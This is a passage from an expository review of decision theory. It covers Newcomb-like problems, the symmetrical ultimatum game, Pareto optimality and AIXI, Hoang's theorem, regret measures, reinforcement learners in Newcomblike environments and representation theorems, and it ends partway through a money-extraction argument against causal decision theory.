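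One participant interpreted the separate test as the offer itself, so that the envelope contains $100 if your choice differs from a simulated B's. On this reading, B's best plan is to take the $1 with a probability of about 0.495 and the envelope otherwise, which averages about $26. Someone else who always takes the envelope averages about $50.50. If B always took the envelope, no one could outdo it, but B would get only $2.

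### The symmetrical ultimatum game

Another forum argument, aimed at logical decision theories, uses a game in which your opponent follows the same theory you do. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least 1. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise both get nothing.

For any theory X, we can pose the problem of playing this game against a follower of X. Two followers of X playing each other are in identical situations and have at most $10 between them, so neither can average more than $5. Suppose we replace one of them with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. If the remaining player reasons that $1 is better than nothing, it names $1 and the rock gets $9, which is more than a follower of X could average in the rock's place.

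X could instead recommend refusing the rock's demand, at least sometimes. But then X does worse against the rock than an agent who always names $1 and gets $1. One suggested compromise is to name $1 with probability slightly under 5/9. The rock then averages a little under $5, so nobody gains by imitating it. However, a player who meets a rock that is there by accident averages about 56 cents instead of a dollar.

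Defenders of logical decision theories object that you can't profit from this by turning yourself into a rock, because an opponent who understood why you had committed to $9 would refuse to give in. The game is also unfair by the definition, since the opponent responds to how the number came about as well as to the number itself. The reply is that meeting someone who follows your own theory is a reasonable situation, and a test that excludes it is too narrow. Both points seem partly right. The game shows that no theory does best against every opponent, but rocks aren't good at the game in general, since two rocks playing each other get nothing.

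### Judging theories by the problems we expect

Wei Dai, who has proposed a logical decision theory, doubts that defining a class of fair problems is useful. He suggests looking for the theory that offers the best trade-offs over the problems that we, or our AIs, will face. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* makes a similar suggestion. On this approach, the ten-box problem counts against A only to the extent that predictors are likely to run A and empty the box it picks. Someone replied to Dai that studying fair problems can still produce insights, since one conception of fairness leads to CDT and another to TDT.

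Dai's suggestion answers the charge that every theory has some problem that defeats it. But it requires a probability for each problem, and people who disagree about those probabilities may rank the theories differently. In the earlier table, always one-boxing is much better if 90% of predictors are ordinary and much worse if 90% are reversed. To avoid choosing probabilities, one might require only *Pareto optimality*, a weaker condition. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

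### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Marcus Hutter cited Pareto optimality as a merit of AIXI, an idealised agent he designed. AIXI uses a prior like Solomonoff's over all computable environments and picks the acts with the highest expected reward. Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, quotes Hutter describing a decision maker that "makes optimal decisions in any environment", given only that the environment is computable. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved that policies of this kind are Pareto optimal, and called this a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

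Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that the condition excludes nothing. In their setting, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. A policy specifies an act for every possible history. Its value is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted so that the total is finite.

For any policy P, even one of doing nothing, no policy Q does at least as well in every computable environment and better in one. If Q does better than P in some environment, there must be a history, possible under both policies, after which they act differently. We can construct an environment that replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next act is the one P prescribes and 0 forever otherwise. P does better than Q in this environment.

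The theorem assumes finitely many acts and observations, and a class of environments that includes all computable ones (strictly, all those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). Leike and Hutter note that much smaller classes would suffice, because the environment in the proof needs only finitely many states. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the theorem for a differently defined class of computable environments.

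The environments in the proof respond only to what the agent has done so far, not to its code or its future acts, so no predictor is involved. As in the theorems about learning, policies fail because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. The theorem shows only that Pareto optimality can't distinguish between policies, not that all policies are equally good on average.

Giving some environments more weight than others can make one policy score higher than another. Leike and Hutter examine a measure called Legg-Hutter intelligence, a policy's average value over computable environments, with more weight on those with shorter programs. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same weights as AIXI. But program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.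 For any computable policy, some choice of machine gives that policy a score as close as you like to the maximum. An AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure built with another.

Leike and Hutter prove this with a *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy P, the prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows P but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The remaining weight can be small enough that the agent expects at most about 0.0099 from deviating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent then follows P as long as it expects P to yield more than 0.01. Because it never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not end its rewards. The choice of machine matters much less in pure prediction, where it changes the number of errors by at most a constant.

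Leike and Hutter's review leaves one criterion that is both achievable and non-trivial. It requires the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value to go to zero over time, and AIXI doesn't meet it. Leike and Hutter are not convinced the criterion is a good one, because an agent can satisfy it by walking into a trap where even the best policy earns very little.

### Hoang's theorem

The agents in Leike and Hutter's theorem don't know their environment, and the environment can't predict them. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a result in which the agent knows the rules and where the prize is, and the predictor knows what the agent believes. Hoang divides an agent into an *epistemic system*, which assigns probabilities, and a *decision system*, which chooses. The epistemic system *counterfactually prefers* option X if, where R is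 the reward,

E(R | X) ≥ E(R | Y) for every alternative Y.

These are ordinary conditional expectations, so this is the standard EDT uses. The theorem states that for some problem with n options, any such agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making a counterfactually bad choice.

The proof uses n opaque boxes and a predictor that has the same data and prior as the epistemic system. The predictor can therefore calculate the probability that the epistemic system assigns to the agent's taking each box. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/n or less. The predictor puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box whose probability is at most 1/n. The epistemic system can do the same calculation, so it knows where the prize is, but it assigns a probability of at most 1/n to the agent's taking that box. With ten boxes, it is at least 90% confident that the agent will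 miss the prize.

The epistemic system can't solve this problem by passing the prize's location to the decision system. If the decision system reliably acted on that information, the epistemic system would predict this and assign the winning box a probability above 1/n of being chosen. The predictor would then have put the prize in a different box.

The theorem requires the epistemic system to give every option some positive probability, because the expected reward of an option with probability zero is undefined. It also requires certainty that the predictor shares the agent's data and prior and follows the stated rule. If this is only nearly certain, the bound falls only slightly.

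The bound applies to the probability the agent assigns to choosing badly, which may differ from how often it does so. Suppose there are two boxes and the epistemic system assigns probability 1/2 to the agent taking each, so the prize is in box one. If the decision system always takes box one and the epistemic system doesn't know this, the agent wins. It is also doubtful that the problem is fair in Yudkowsky's sense, since two agents who take the same box can get different rewards because they had different expectations about themselves.

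The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI's framework does not allow the reward for an act to depend on how probable the agent thought the act was. Hoang considers this restriction unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world it acts in, where others can study it. He concludes that a decision algorithm can achieve counterfactual optimization on many problems but cannot guarantee it on all of them. He tentatively compares his result to the No Free Lunch theorems and suggests looking for a desirable property that only one family of decision algorithms has. Proving that only one family has such a property would favour that family only for people who already agreed that the property was desirable.

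## Whether winnings can rank decision theories

Most people want a decision theory whose followers do well, so winnings look like a test that both one-boxers and two-boxers could accept. Both sides agree that one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem far richer than two-boxers, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to take one box.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The computer scientists Oesterheld and Conitzer give the argument in its simplest form, which is that followers of CDT tend to walk away from Newcomb's problem with less money than followers of EDT. The argument is usually named after David Lewis's 1981 article "Why ain'cha rich?" It is more than the boast of a gambler who made a bad bet and got lucky, because anyone who understands Newcomb's problem can predict which group will leave with a million.

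Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes the philosopher Christopher Meacham's principle that if we expect people who use one theory to end up generally richer than people who use another, we have at least a prima facie reason to favour the first.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and Lewis (1981) replied for the causal side. They accepted that two-boxers end up poorer, but denied that this reflects badly on their reasoning. In their view, taking one box is irrational, and the predictor rewards people it expects to act irrationally. A person whom the predictor expected to take both boxes could not have won the million, and could only choose between $1,000 and nothing.

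People often shorten this reply to "the predictor rewards irrationality", which Greene thinks is false if taken literally. Newcomb's predictor looks only for one-boxing rather than irrationality as such, and whether one-boxing is irrational is the question in dispute. Greene thinks two-boxers should drop the slogan and accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

Yudkowsky rejects this. "Rational agents should WIN", he wrote in the blog post *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He proposes to look first at which agents leave with the most money, and to work out from that what counts as reasonable. He also asks the reader to imagine that their daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal, that the visible box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and that the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. Would they still insist on the "reasonable" choice? The example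 makes the loss from two-boxing more vivid, but the dominance reasoning is the same for serums as for dollars, so a consistent two-boxer will still take both boxes.

The causal side's best-known answer comes from James Joyce's 1999 book on CDT, which *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes at length. In Joyce's version of the problem, a psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The Friday before, he put $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Rachel accepts and Irene refuses. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type who refuses. Rachel can say yes, because refusers tend to have a million in the bank. But she is wishing for Irene's options, and she can still think that people of either type should take the $1,000.

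Yudkowsky replies that a rational person should never envy somebody else's mere choice. It would make sense for Rachel to envy Irene if the psychologist paid people for having a certain gene. But he pays them for refusing, and Rachel could have refused. Yudkowsky admits that this isn't a knockdown objection to CDT. The objection depends on whether the million in Irene's account is part of her circumstances or part of her choice. Rachel counts it among the circumstances because it was there before Irene did anything, while Yudkowsky counts it with the choice because it depends on nothing else about her.

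### Two scoreboards for the same game

Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor with 99% accuracy, and it predicts exactly 990 of each group correctly. Then 990 of the one-boxers and 10 of the two-boxers find the million. The table gives each group's average winnings, and what the same people would have won on average by making the other choice with the contents of their boxes unchanged.

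| | What they won | What they would have won by switching, boxes unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-boxers | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 1,000 two-boxers | $11,000 | $10,000 |

One-boxers are $979,000 ahead in the first column, but within either row, taking both boxes is $1,000 better. Both sides can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which comparison measures how well a decision theory does.

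The first comparison uses EDT's own standard, since the average payoff of the people who took one box estimates the expected payoff conditional on taking one box. The second uses CDT's, because it holds fixed what the act can't influence. To show that a theory cost its follower money, you have to say what the follower would have received under a different theory, and CDT and EDT differ on that. Caspar Oesterheld, one of the two computer scientists above, has argued that for this reason there is no agreed way to compare decision theories even on a single problem, and that settling on a measure is probably as hard as settling on a theory.

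The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* distinguishes eight things that "theory X is better than theory Y" could mean. One is that X's recommended act would bring more than Y's if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice. CDT wins on this meaning, because the forecast was about the agent without the miracle. Another is that actual agents who more often act as X recommends do better than those who more often act as Y recommends. EDT wins on this one more or less by definition. Other meanings concern agents who adopt a theory, or programmers who build agents to follow one.

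The post concludes that there is no fact about which theory is best, just as there is none about which programming language is best. That conclusion is too strong, because a list of possible standards doesn't show that they are all equally good. A causal decision theorist will say that only the first standard matters when you are deciding what to do. One commenter also objects that people working before modern chemistry might just as naturally have concluded that there was no best way to classify materials. But the list does show that "which theory wins?" has no answer until somebody picks a standard, and the standards on it are not neutral.

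### Do one-boxers and two-boxers have the same opportunities?

Causal decision theorists say the first column of the table is an unfair comparison, because most one-boxers had a million dollars in front of them and most two-boxers did not. They say we should instead compare people whose boxes had the same contents.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $1,000,000 (990 people) | $0 (10 people) |
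| Two-boxers | $1,001,000 (10 people) | $1,000 (990 people) |

After matching, the two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead in both columns. Their group average is lower only because so few of them had a full box. The chewing-gum case described earlier has the same structure, and most people think we should compare carriers of the gene with other carriers, and non-carriers with other non-carriers.

An evidential decision theorist can answer that all 2,000 players did have the same opportunity. Each of them saw $1,000 in one box and a closed box beside it, knew the same rules, and was free to take the closed box alone. Matching players by the contents of the closed box sorts them by something that none of them knew and that varied almost perfectly with their choices. Yudkowsky makes the comparison that if the task is to decide whether to jump off a cliff, we shouldn't say that the people who stay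 on top have an unfair advantage over the people who jump.

The comparison is a little unfair to the causal side, because jumping causes the fall and one-boxing doesn't cause the million. But appealing to that difference assumes that only causal differences matter. Ian Wells (2019) has continued this debate for the causal side and Arif Ahmed (2020) for the evidential side. Wells also constructed a different problem in which, he argued, followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having equal opportunities. Ahmed denied that the problem shows this.

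Whether two people have equal opportunities seems to depend on what one already thinks a choice can be credited with. One-boxers and two-boxers usually have different opportunities if equality requires the world outside them to be the same when they choose, but equal opportunities if it requires only that they have the same information and available acts. The meaning of "opportunity" doesn't settle which standard to use.

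### Success-first theories

The argument from winnings was meant to support EDT, but Greene thinks it doesn't, because EDT's success does not generalise. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT take both boxes, just as followers of CDT do. An accurate predictor expects this, so both usually find only $1,000. Somebody who would leave the $1,000 behind usually finds a million, and can direct the same taunt at both.

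Greene calls theories that aim at this wider kind of success *success-first*. He thinks we should use thought experiments to test a decision theory roughly as a pharmacologist tests a drug, by varying one thing and observing what follows. He takes the method from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose you and a stranger in another room must each name heads or tails, and you both win a prize if you match. According to Greene, under orthodox game theory, each of you should pick at random, which succeeds half the time. In practice, a large majority of people say "heads". If 80% do, two strangers match 68% of the time. Schelling inferred that a rule that succeeds more often than chance is rational, even if no one can derive it from axioms.

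An experiment needs an *independent variable*, which is what the experimenter changes. Greene traces the whole dispute over Newcomb's problem to the choice of this variable. If we vary the *act* and keep everything else the same, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. If we vary the agent's *decision theory* before the predictor examines the agent, agents with a one-boxing theory tend to get $1,000,000 and agents with a two-boxing theory tend to get $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so on Greene's view one can favour one-boxing and still define expected utility in causal terms.

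The case of Susan shows how this differs from comparing group averages. Susan enjoys smoking, and believes that it is harmless in itself but that a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. As with the chewing gum, a crude comparison of smokers and non-smokers would favour giving up. But suppose an experimenter gave some people a theory that recommends smoking and others a theory that forbids it. The lesion would be equally common in both groups, since neither a person's acts nor their theory affects it, and the first group would have more pleasure and no more cancer. Greene therefore sets two tests for a success-first theory: it must recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and it must allow Susan to smoke.

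Nozick's reader is confident in the predictor, but if that confidence is misplaced, one-boxers may not get rich. Greene therefore stipulates that the agent's probabilities match the real chances. He also assumes that the agent has unlimited time to think, and he excludes problems that reward or punish an agent for its theory as such (a condition much like the fairness condition discussed earlier). He compares these conditions to excluding patients who don't have the flu from a trial of a flu drug, since it would make no sense to count them.

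None of the three existing theories Greene examines passes both tests without trouble. Each requires the agent to carry out a plan that looked best from some earlier point of view, but they differ about which point of view that is.

David Gauthier proposed that if following a plan maximises expected utility at some time, you should later do what the plan requires. He did not say which time, so the proposal gives no definite answer: a plan to take one box is best before the predictor makes its forecast, and a plan to take both is best afterwards.

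Edward McClennen tied the evaluation to the moment when the agent resolves to follow a plan. That works for an agent who hears about the predictor early enough. In the usual story, the agent learns of the prediction only when she sees the boxes, so she has made no resolution, and McClennen's theory agrees with CDT.

Meacham replaced actual resolutions with hypothetical ones. On this view, an agent should follow the complete strategy it would have chosen using its initial probabilities, before it had any evidence. Meacham left open whether to evaluate strategies causally or evidentially. Greene argues that Susan smokes only on the causal reading, but that reading creates a difficulty in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made its forecast at noon on July 1st, an agent with no evidence doesn't know whether it is now before or after that time. With a nearly perfect predictor, committing to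 one box gains $999,000 if the forecast is still to come and loses $1,000 if it has already happened. The agent should therefore commit only if it assigns a probability above 0.001 to the forecast being still to come. It is hard to see how an agent with no evidence could assign any probability to that, or why the right choice in Newcomb's problem should depend on it.

Greene suggests that functional decision theory might avoid this, because it isn't framed in terms of causation and time. His own approach, however, is limited by when the predictor makes its forecast. If the forecast was made before you were born, no theory you adopt can affect it. Greene says an experiment on such a case tests the process that produces agents, not the agents' rationality. A committed one-boxer may find this unsatisfying, because the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy could be the same whether the forecast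 was made last Friday or a century ago, and one-boxers would be just as rich.

Greene's reason for varying theories rather than acts is that it would be strange for rationality to be a handicap. Bad luck, false beliefs and weak abilities can keep people from getting what they want, but among people who don't differ in these, we might expect those who do best to be the most rational. This has some appeal, but it is the claim that Gibbard, Harper and Lewis deny. Greene grants that someone who judges rationality by the effects of acts has no puzzle to solve and should accept the poorer result.

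Comparing theories instead of acts would not guarantee a winner either. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment. The forum post *How can we compare decision theories?* gives an analogy from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where every strategy has some opponent against whom another strategy would have done better. If a strategy ever cooperates, it does worse than it could have against an opponent who always defects. A strategy that opens by defecting does worse than it could have against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then never again.

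### Measuring regret

Letting an agent play Newcomb's problem repeatedly to see what it learns, without choosing a standard in advance, raises the same difficulty if we then measure its success by *regret*, as is common in the study of learning algorithms. Regret is the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned with the best fixed choice. The second amount depends on whether we hold the predictions fixed or let them vary with the choice.

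Suppose you play T rounds against a perfect predictor. We can calculate your regret in two ways. In one, we keep the contents of every box fixed and calculate what a different choice would have won. In the other, we let the predictor react to the different choice.

| Regret per round | Boxes held fixed | Predictor may react |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000 | $0 |
| Always take both boxes | $0 | $999,000 |

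An agent who always takes one box earns $1,000,000 a round. The million-dollar box was full every round, so with its contents held fixed, the agent could have earned $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. An agent who always takes both earns $1,000 a round. The million-dollar box was empty every round, so this agent could not have done better with its contents held fixed. But if the predictor reacts to the agent's choices, the agent could have earned $1,000,000 a round by always taking one box.

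An agent may also vary its choices. If it takes both boxes in k of the T rounds, then

- regret with the boxes held fixed = $1,000 × (T − k)
- regret if the predictor may react = $999,000 × k

The average regret per round goes to zero on the first measure only if the agent almost always takes both boxes in the long run, and on the second only if it almost always takes one. No learner can therefore succeed on both, and choosing a measure already means siding with one-boxing or two-boxing. A two-boxer will reject the second measure, even though $999,000 is so much more than $1,000, because the $999,000 was never available in any of the rounds that were actually played.

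### What learning agents do

Suppose an agent records its winnings each time it takes one box and each time it takes two, and repeats whichever act has the better average. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about each act, the averages approach EDT's expected values, so the agent settles on one box. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, makes the general point that learning this way results in EDT. He calls the proof trivial, since the average reward after an act estimates the expected reward conditional on that act, but adds that people often find the conclusion surprising.

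An early experiment is consistent with this. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested standard learning agents on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned the solution that maximises expected utility because, according to the paper, such agents maximise their total expected reward. The paper mentions techniques from CDT as an alternative for cases where that behaviour is unwelcome.

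The result changes if the predictor forecasts the agent's policy rather than each separate act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this case and begins with a practical example. Suppose a self-driving car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat the car the same on both kinds of day, and the careful days probably look better. But if the car is always careful and everyone knows it, other drivers may cut it off and refuse it the right of way. The randomised test holds the other drivers' expectations fixed, much as the first measure of regret holds the boxes fixed.

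In an ordinary learning problem, the reward depends on the agent's situation and its act. Bell and colleagues let it depend on the policy too, meaning here the probabilities with which the agent chooses its acts. Their version of Newcomb's problem has small payoffs. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy gives to taking one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. A full box is worth 10 and the visible box is worth 5, so the average rewards are

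- taking one box: 10p
- taking both boxes: 5 + 10p

For any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But a policy of taking one box with probability p has an average reward of p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p. This average is highest, at 10, when the agent always takes one box, and is 5 when it always takes both.

The agents in the paper are *value-based* learners. They keep an estimate of the reward for each act, usually choose the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others. Suppose such an agent takes one box 90% of the time. Its rewards average 9 when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both, so if it keeps this policy for long, its estimate for taking both will be higher. If it instead takes both boxes except in very rare experiments, it gets about 5 for taking both and about 0 for taking one, so it has no reason to change.

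Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually chooses the act it estimates to be best almost always, then any policy it converges to is *strongly ratifiable*: every act the policy ever takes is the best one, given that the agent has that policy. In their Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is always to take both boxes, so the learner can't converge to the policy that would earn it the most.

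The theorem doesn't show that the learner will converge. For learners that nearly always choose the act they estimate to be best, the paper also derives conditions on how often they take each act in the long run. In Newcomb's problem, these conditions rule out a lasting split between the two acts, because a split would require always taking one box and always taking both to earn the same amount, and they earn 10 and 5. The conditions don't rule out a learner that takes one box in almost every round without converging. Whenever it starts taking both, the opaque box is usually empty, so its estimate for taking both falls, and it may return to taking one box while its estimate for that is still high.

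The amount of exploration matters too. A learner that tries some acts only finitely many times has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the acts it continues to take are equally good under its policy. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, so a learner that stops experimenting early enough can remain a one-boxer. It never finds out that taking both boxes would have brought 5 more, and it ends up with more money than if it had found out.

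Ratifiable policies needn't be good ones in other games either. Suppose you and an opponent each choose a or b, and you each get 2 if you both choose a, 1 if you both choose b, and nothing if you differ. If your opponent always follows the same policy as you, three policies are ratifiable: always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3. They earn 2, 1 and 2/3 on average, and the theorem allows a learner to converge to any of them.

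In other problems the ratifiable policy is also the best one. Bell and colleagues ran experiments on variants of Death in Damascus, in which Death predicts whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and goes there. In their asymmetric variant, escaping Death is worth 10, meeting him in Damascus is worth 0, and meeting him in Aleppo is worth 5. The only ratifiable policy, going to Aleppo with probability 2/3, is also the best. It earns about 6.7 on average, whereas always going to Aleppo earns 5.

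They tested *softmax* learners, which choose better-looking acts more often but not always. A "temperature" controls how random the choices are, and it falls over time. Each trial lasted 5,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 20,000 trials for most cooling rates and 510,000 for each rate in a narrow range. The learners reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

In other games the learners didn't settle. One was a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner does. In five runs with a learner that made a random choice 1% of the time, its behaviour swung from one move to another in cycles that kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues believe that such learners never converge in this game but could not prove it. They did prove that softmax learners never converge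 in another game with three acts, designed so that the learner moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

The Newcomb result reflects a causal standard that the designers built into the learners, so it doesn't show that experience supports CDT. These learners estimate the value of each act under their current policy, and give the act no credit for what the predictor does in response to the policy. Oesterheld's learner takes one box because its predictor responds to each act, so the act's average reward includes the response. A method that estimated the value of whole policies would learn that always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. Bell and colleagues say such methods would in principle avoid the failures they describe, but they don't know how practical the methods would be.

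Later work has moved in that direction. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes the theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Its agents, built for simple repeated choices and Newcomb-like problems, consider a set of probability distributions and plan for the worst expected result among them. The paper claims an advantage over ordinary learners in the worst case. Worst-case performance is a further standard, and someone who thinks an agent should maximise its average reward could reject that standard without being mistaken about the results.

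## Axioms, betting losses and intuitions as grounds for a decision theory

Comparing winnings requires a standard of success, and one-boxers and two-boxers use different ones. Decision theorists have therefore looked for other grounds for choosing a theory. Some start from axioms about preference, such as the rule that preferences should not run in a circle. Others check whether a theory leads agents to give money away for nothing, or ask which theory agrees with our firmest judgments about particular cases.

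### What a representation theorem shows

Suppose you would rather go to Cardiff than Bangkok, and to Bangkok than Amsterdam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses this example to explain how preferences can be turned into numbers. Imagine a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and raise the chance of Cardiff until you would be equally happy with the lottery or a trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

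This calculation assumes that you value a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four axioms:

- *Completeness*: you can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: your preferences don't run in a circle.
- *Continuity*: no prize is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same chance in each, doesn't change which you prefer.

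Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that your preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some assignment of utilities represents you as maximising expected utility. You needn't calculate anything or have the utilities in mind.

An Encyclopedia.com entry also titled *Decision Theory* sets out three steps for getting from such a theorem to a claim about how people ought to choose. You state axioms for preferences, argue that rationality requires them, and prove that anyone who satisfies them acts as an expected utility maximiser would. The proof supplies only the third step, so someone who rejects an axiom can accept the theorem and ignore the claim about how people ought to choose. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) also distinguish this use of the theorems from using them to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are.

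### Where the causal and evidential readings enter

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences as well. Savage treats an act as a list that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for example, assigns a comfortable stroll to dry weather and a miserable one to rain. If the agent's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, they match this formula for some probabilities and utilities:

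EU(A) = Σ P(S) × U(outcome of A in S)

The best known of the six axioms is the *sure-thing principle*, which requires you to compare two acts only by the states in which their outcomes differ. Another requires you to like an outcome equally in every state. None of the axioms mentions causes.

The probability of S in this formula doesn't depend on the act, which looks like CDT. But if the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", as in the relabelled columns described earlier, the same formula gives one-boxing the higher expected utility. Savage's states are supposed to be features of the world that the agent can't control, and the two sides disagree about what counts as control.

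In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) describes how Allan Gibbard made Savage's theorem causal by adding two conditions. The agent must be certain what each act would bring about in each state, and certain that the same state would obtain whatever she did. The second condition excludes "the predictor is right" as a state, because a different choice would have made an already fixed forecast wrong. An evidential decision theorist has no reason to accept this condition.

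Joyce also objects that Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over acts for every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that yields a miserable wet stroll in dry weather. Brad Armendt's theorem for CDT has a similar problem because it builds on a theory that requires acts able to compensate for anything. Joyce's example is an act that would leave you indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace.

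The theorem Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids such acts. The agent ranks propositions, and acts are propositions the agent can make true. One of the axioms says that if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" falls between them in the ranking. In the resulting representation, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. EDT calculates the value of an act in this way. For example, "I take one box" could be true with the million there or without it, and with a 99% accurate predictor the weights are 0.99 and 0.01.

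A causal decision theorist can accept all of this as an account of how welcome a piece of news is, but deny that you should perform the act that would be the most welcome news. The reading becomes evidential when we use the ranking of propositions to choose acts. The theorem also has a technical weakness. As Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory*, the agent's preferences do not determine a single probability function.

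Joyce's own theorem removes this weakness by adding axioms about which propositions the agent finds more likely. It also ranks propositions *under a supposition*, so that you can compare how good X would be supposing C with how good Y would be supposing D. It has seven axioms. Roughly, supposing something you already believe for certain changes nothing, whatever you suppose counts as certain while you suppose it, and the ordinary rules for belief and desire still apply under a supposition. The other four make beliefs and preferences comparable across suppositions and consistent with one another. If the agent satisfies all seven, the value of an act is

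V(A) = Σ P(S supposing A) × U(A and S)

The axioms don't specify what kind of supposing this is. Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) distinguishes two kinds. Imagine you wake up and see wet streets. In indicative supposition, you suppose that it *did not* rain last night, still believe that the streets are wet, and conclude that something else made them wet. This kind of supposing never makes you give up a fact you are certain of. In subjunctive supposition, you suppose that it *had not* rained and conclude that the streets would be dry. Evidential decision theorists suppose acts in the indicative and causal decision theorists in the subjunctive. In Newcomb's problem, supposing in the indicative that you take one box raises the probability of the million to 0.99, while supposing it in the subjunctive leaves that probability unchanged.

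| Theorem | What the agent ranks | Where the causal or evidential reading enters |
|---|---|---|
| Savage | Acts, as assignments of outcomes to states | The choice of what counts as a state |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Propositions, including acts | The decision to choose acts by their value as news |
| Joyce | Propositions under a supposition | A condition added to the seven axioms, saying which kind of supposition to use |

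EDT seemed to have an advantage over CDT because it already had Bolker's theorem, and CDT had nothing as good. Joyce wanted to remove that advantage, but his own theorem also helps EDT with an old difficulty. Followers of EDT who are certain that they will take both boxes can't use ordinary conditional probability to evaluate one-boxing, because conditioning on something with probability zero is undefined. Joyce's theorem allows a more general kind of conditional probability that is defined in such cases.

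Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem also adapts easily to functional decision theory. Schwarz disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The theorem requires an act to be certain when you suppose it. But in functional decision theory you suppose that the theory *recommends* the act, which can make the act unlikely. If the theory recommends refusing to pay blackmailers, a blackmailer who can foresee this will probably leave you alone, so you are unlikely to refuse anyone.

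### Arguments from sure loss

One way to defend an axiom is to show that people who violate it will give their money away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the *money pump* as an argument for transitivity. Suppose you own a painting A and would gladly swap it for B, and B for C, but you like A better than C and would pay $1 to swap back. After three trades you own A again and are $1 poorer, and a dealer can repeat the cycle. Similarly, a *Dutch book* is a set of bets that you find acceptable as each is offered but that together guarantee a loss.

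Arguments from betting losses seem more neutral than a comparison of winnings because the agent could have kept its money. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT gains only $1,000 but loses nothing, and it would not pay more than $1,000 to play if it expected an empty box. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore looked for a problem in which a follower of CDT voluntarily pays someone and loses money overall, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

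They imagine a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. You may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and you both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

A follower of CDT reasons as follows. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted you would buy box one and box two, and p₀ the probability that she predicted you would buy neither. Box one contains money unless she predicted you would buy it, so

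- P(money in box one) = p₀ + p₂
- P(money in box two) = p₀ + p₁

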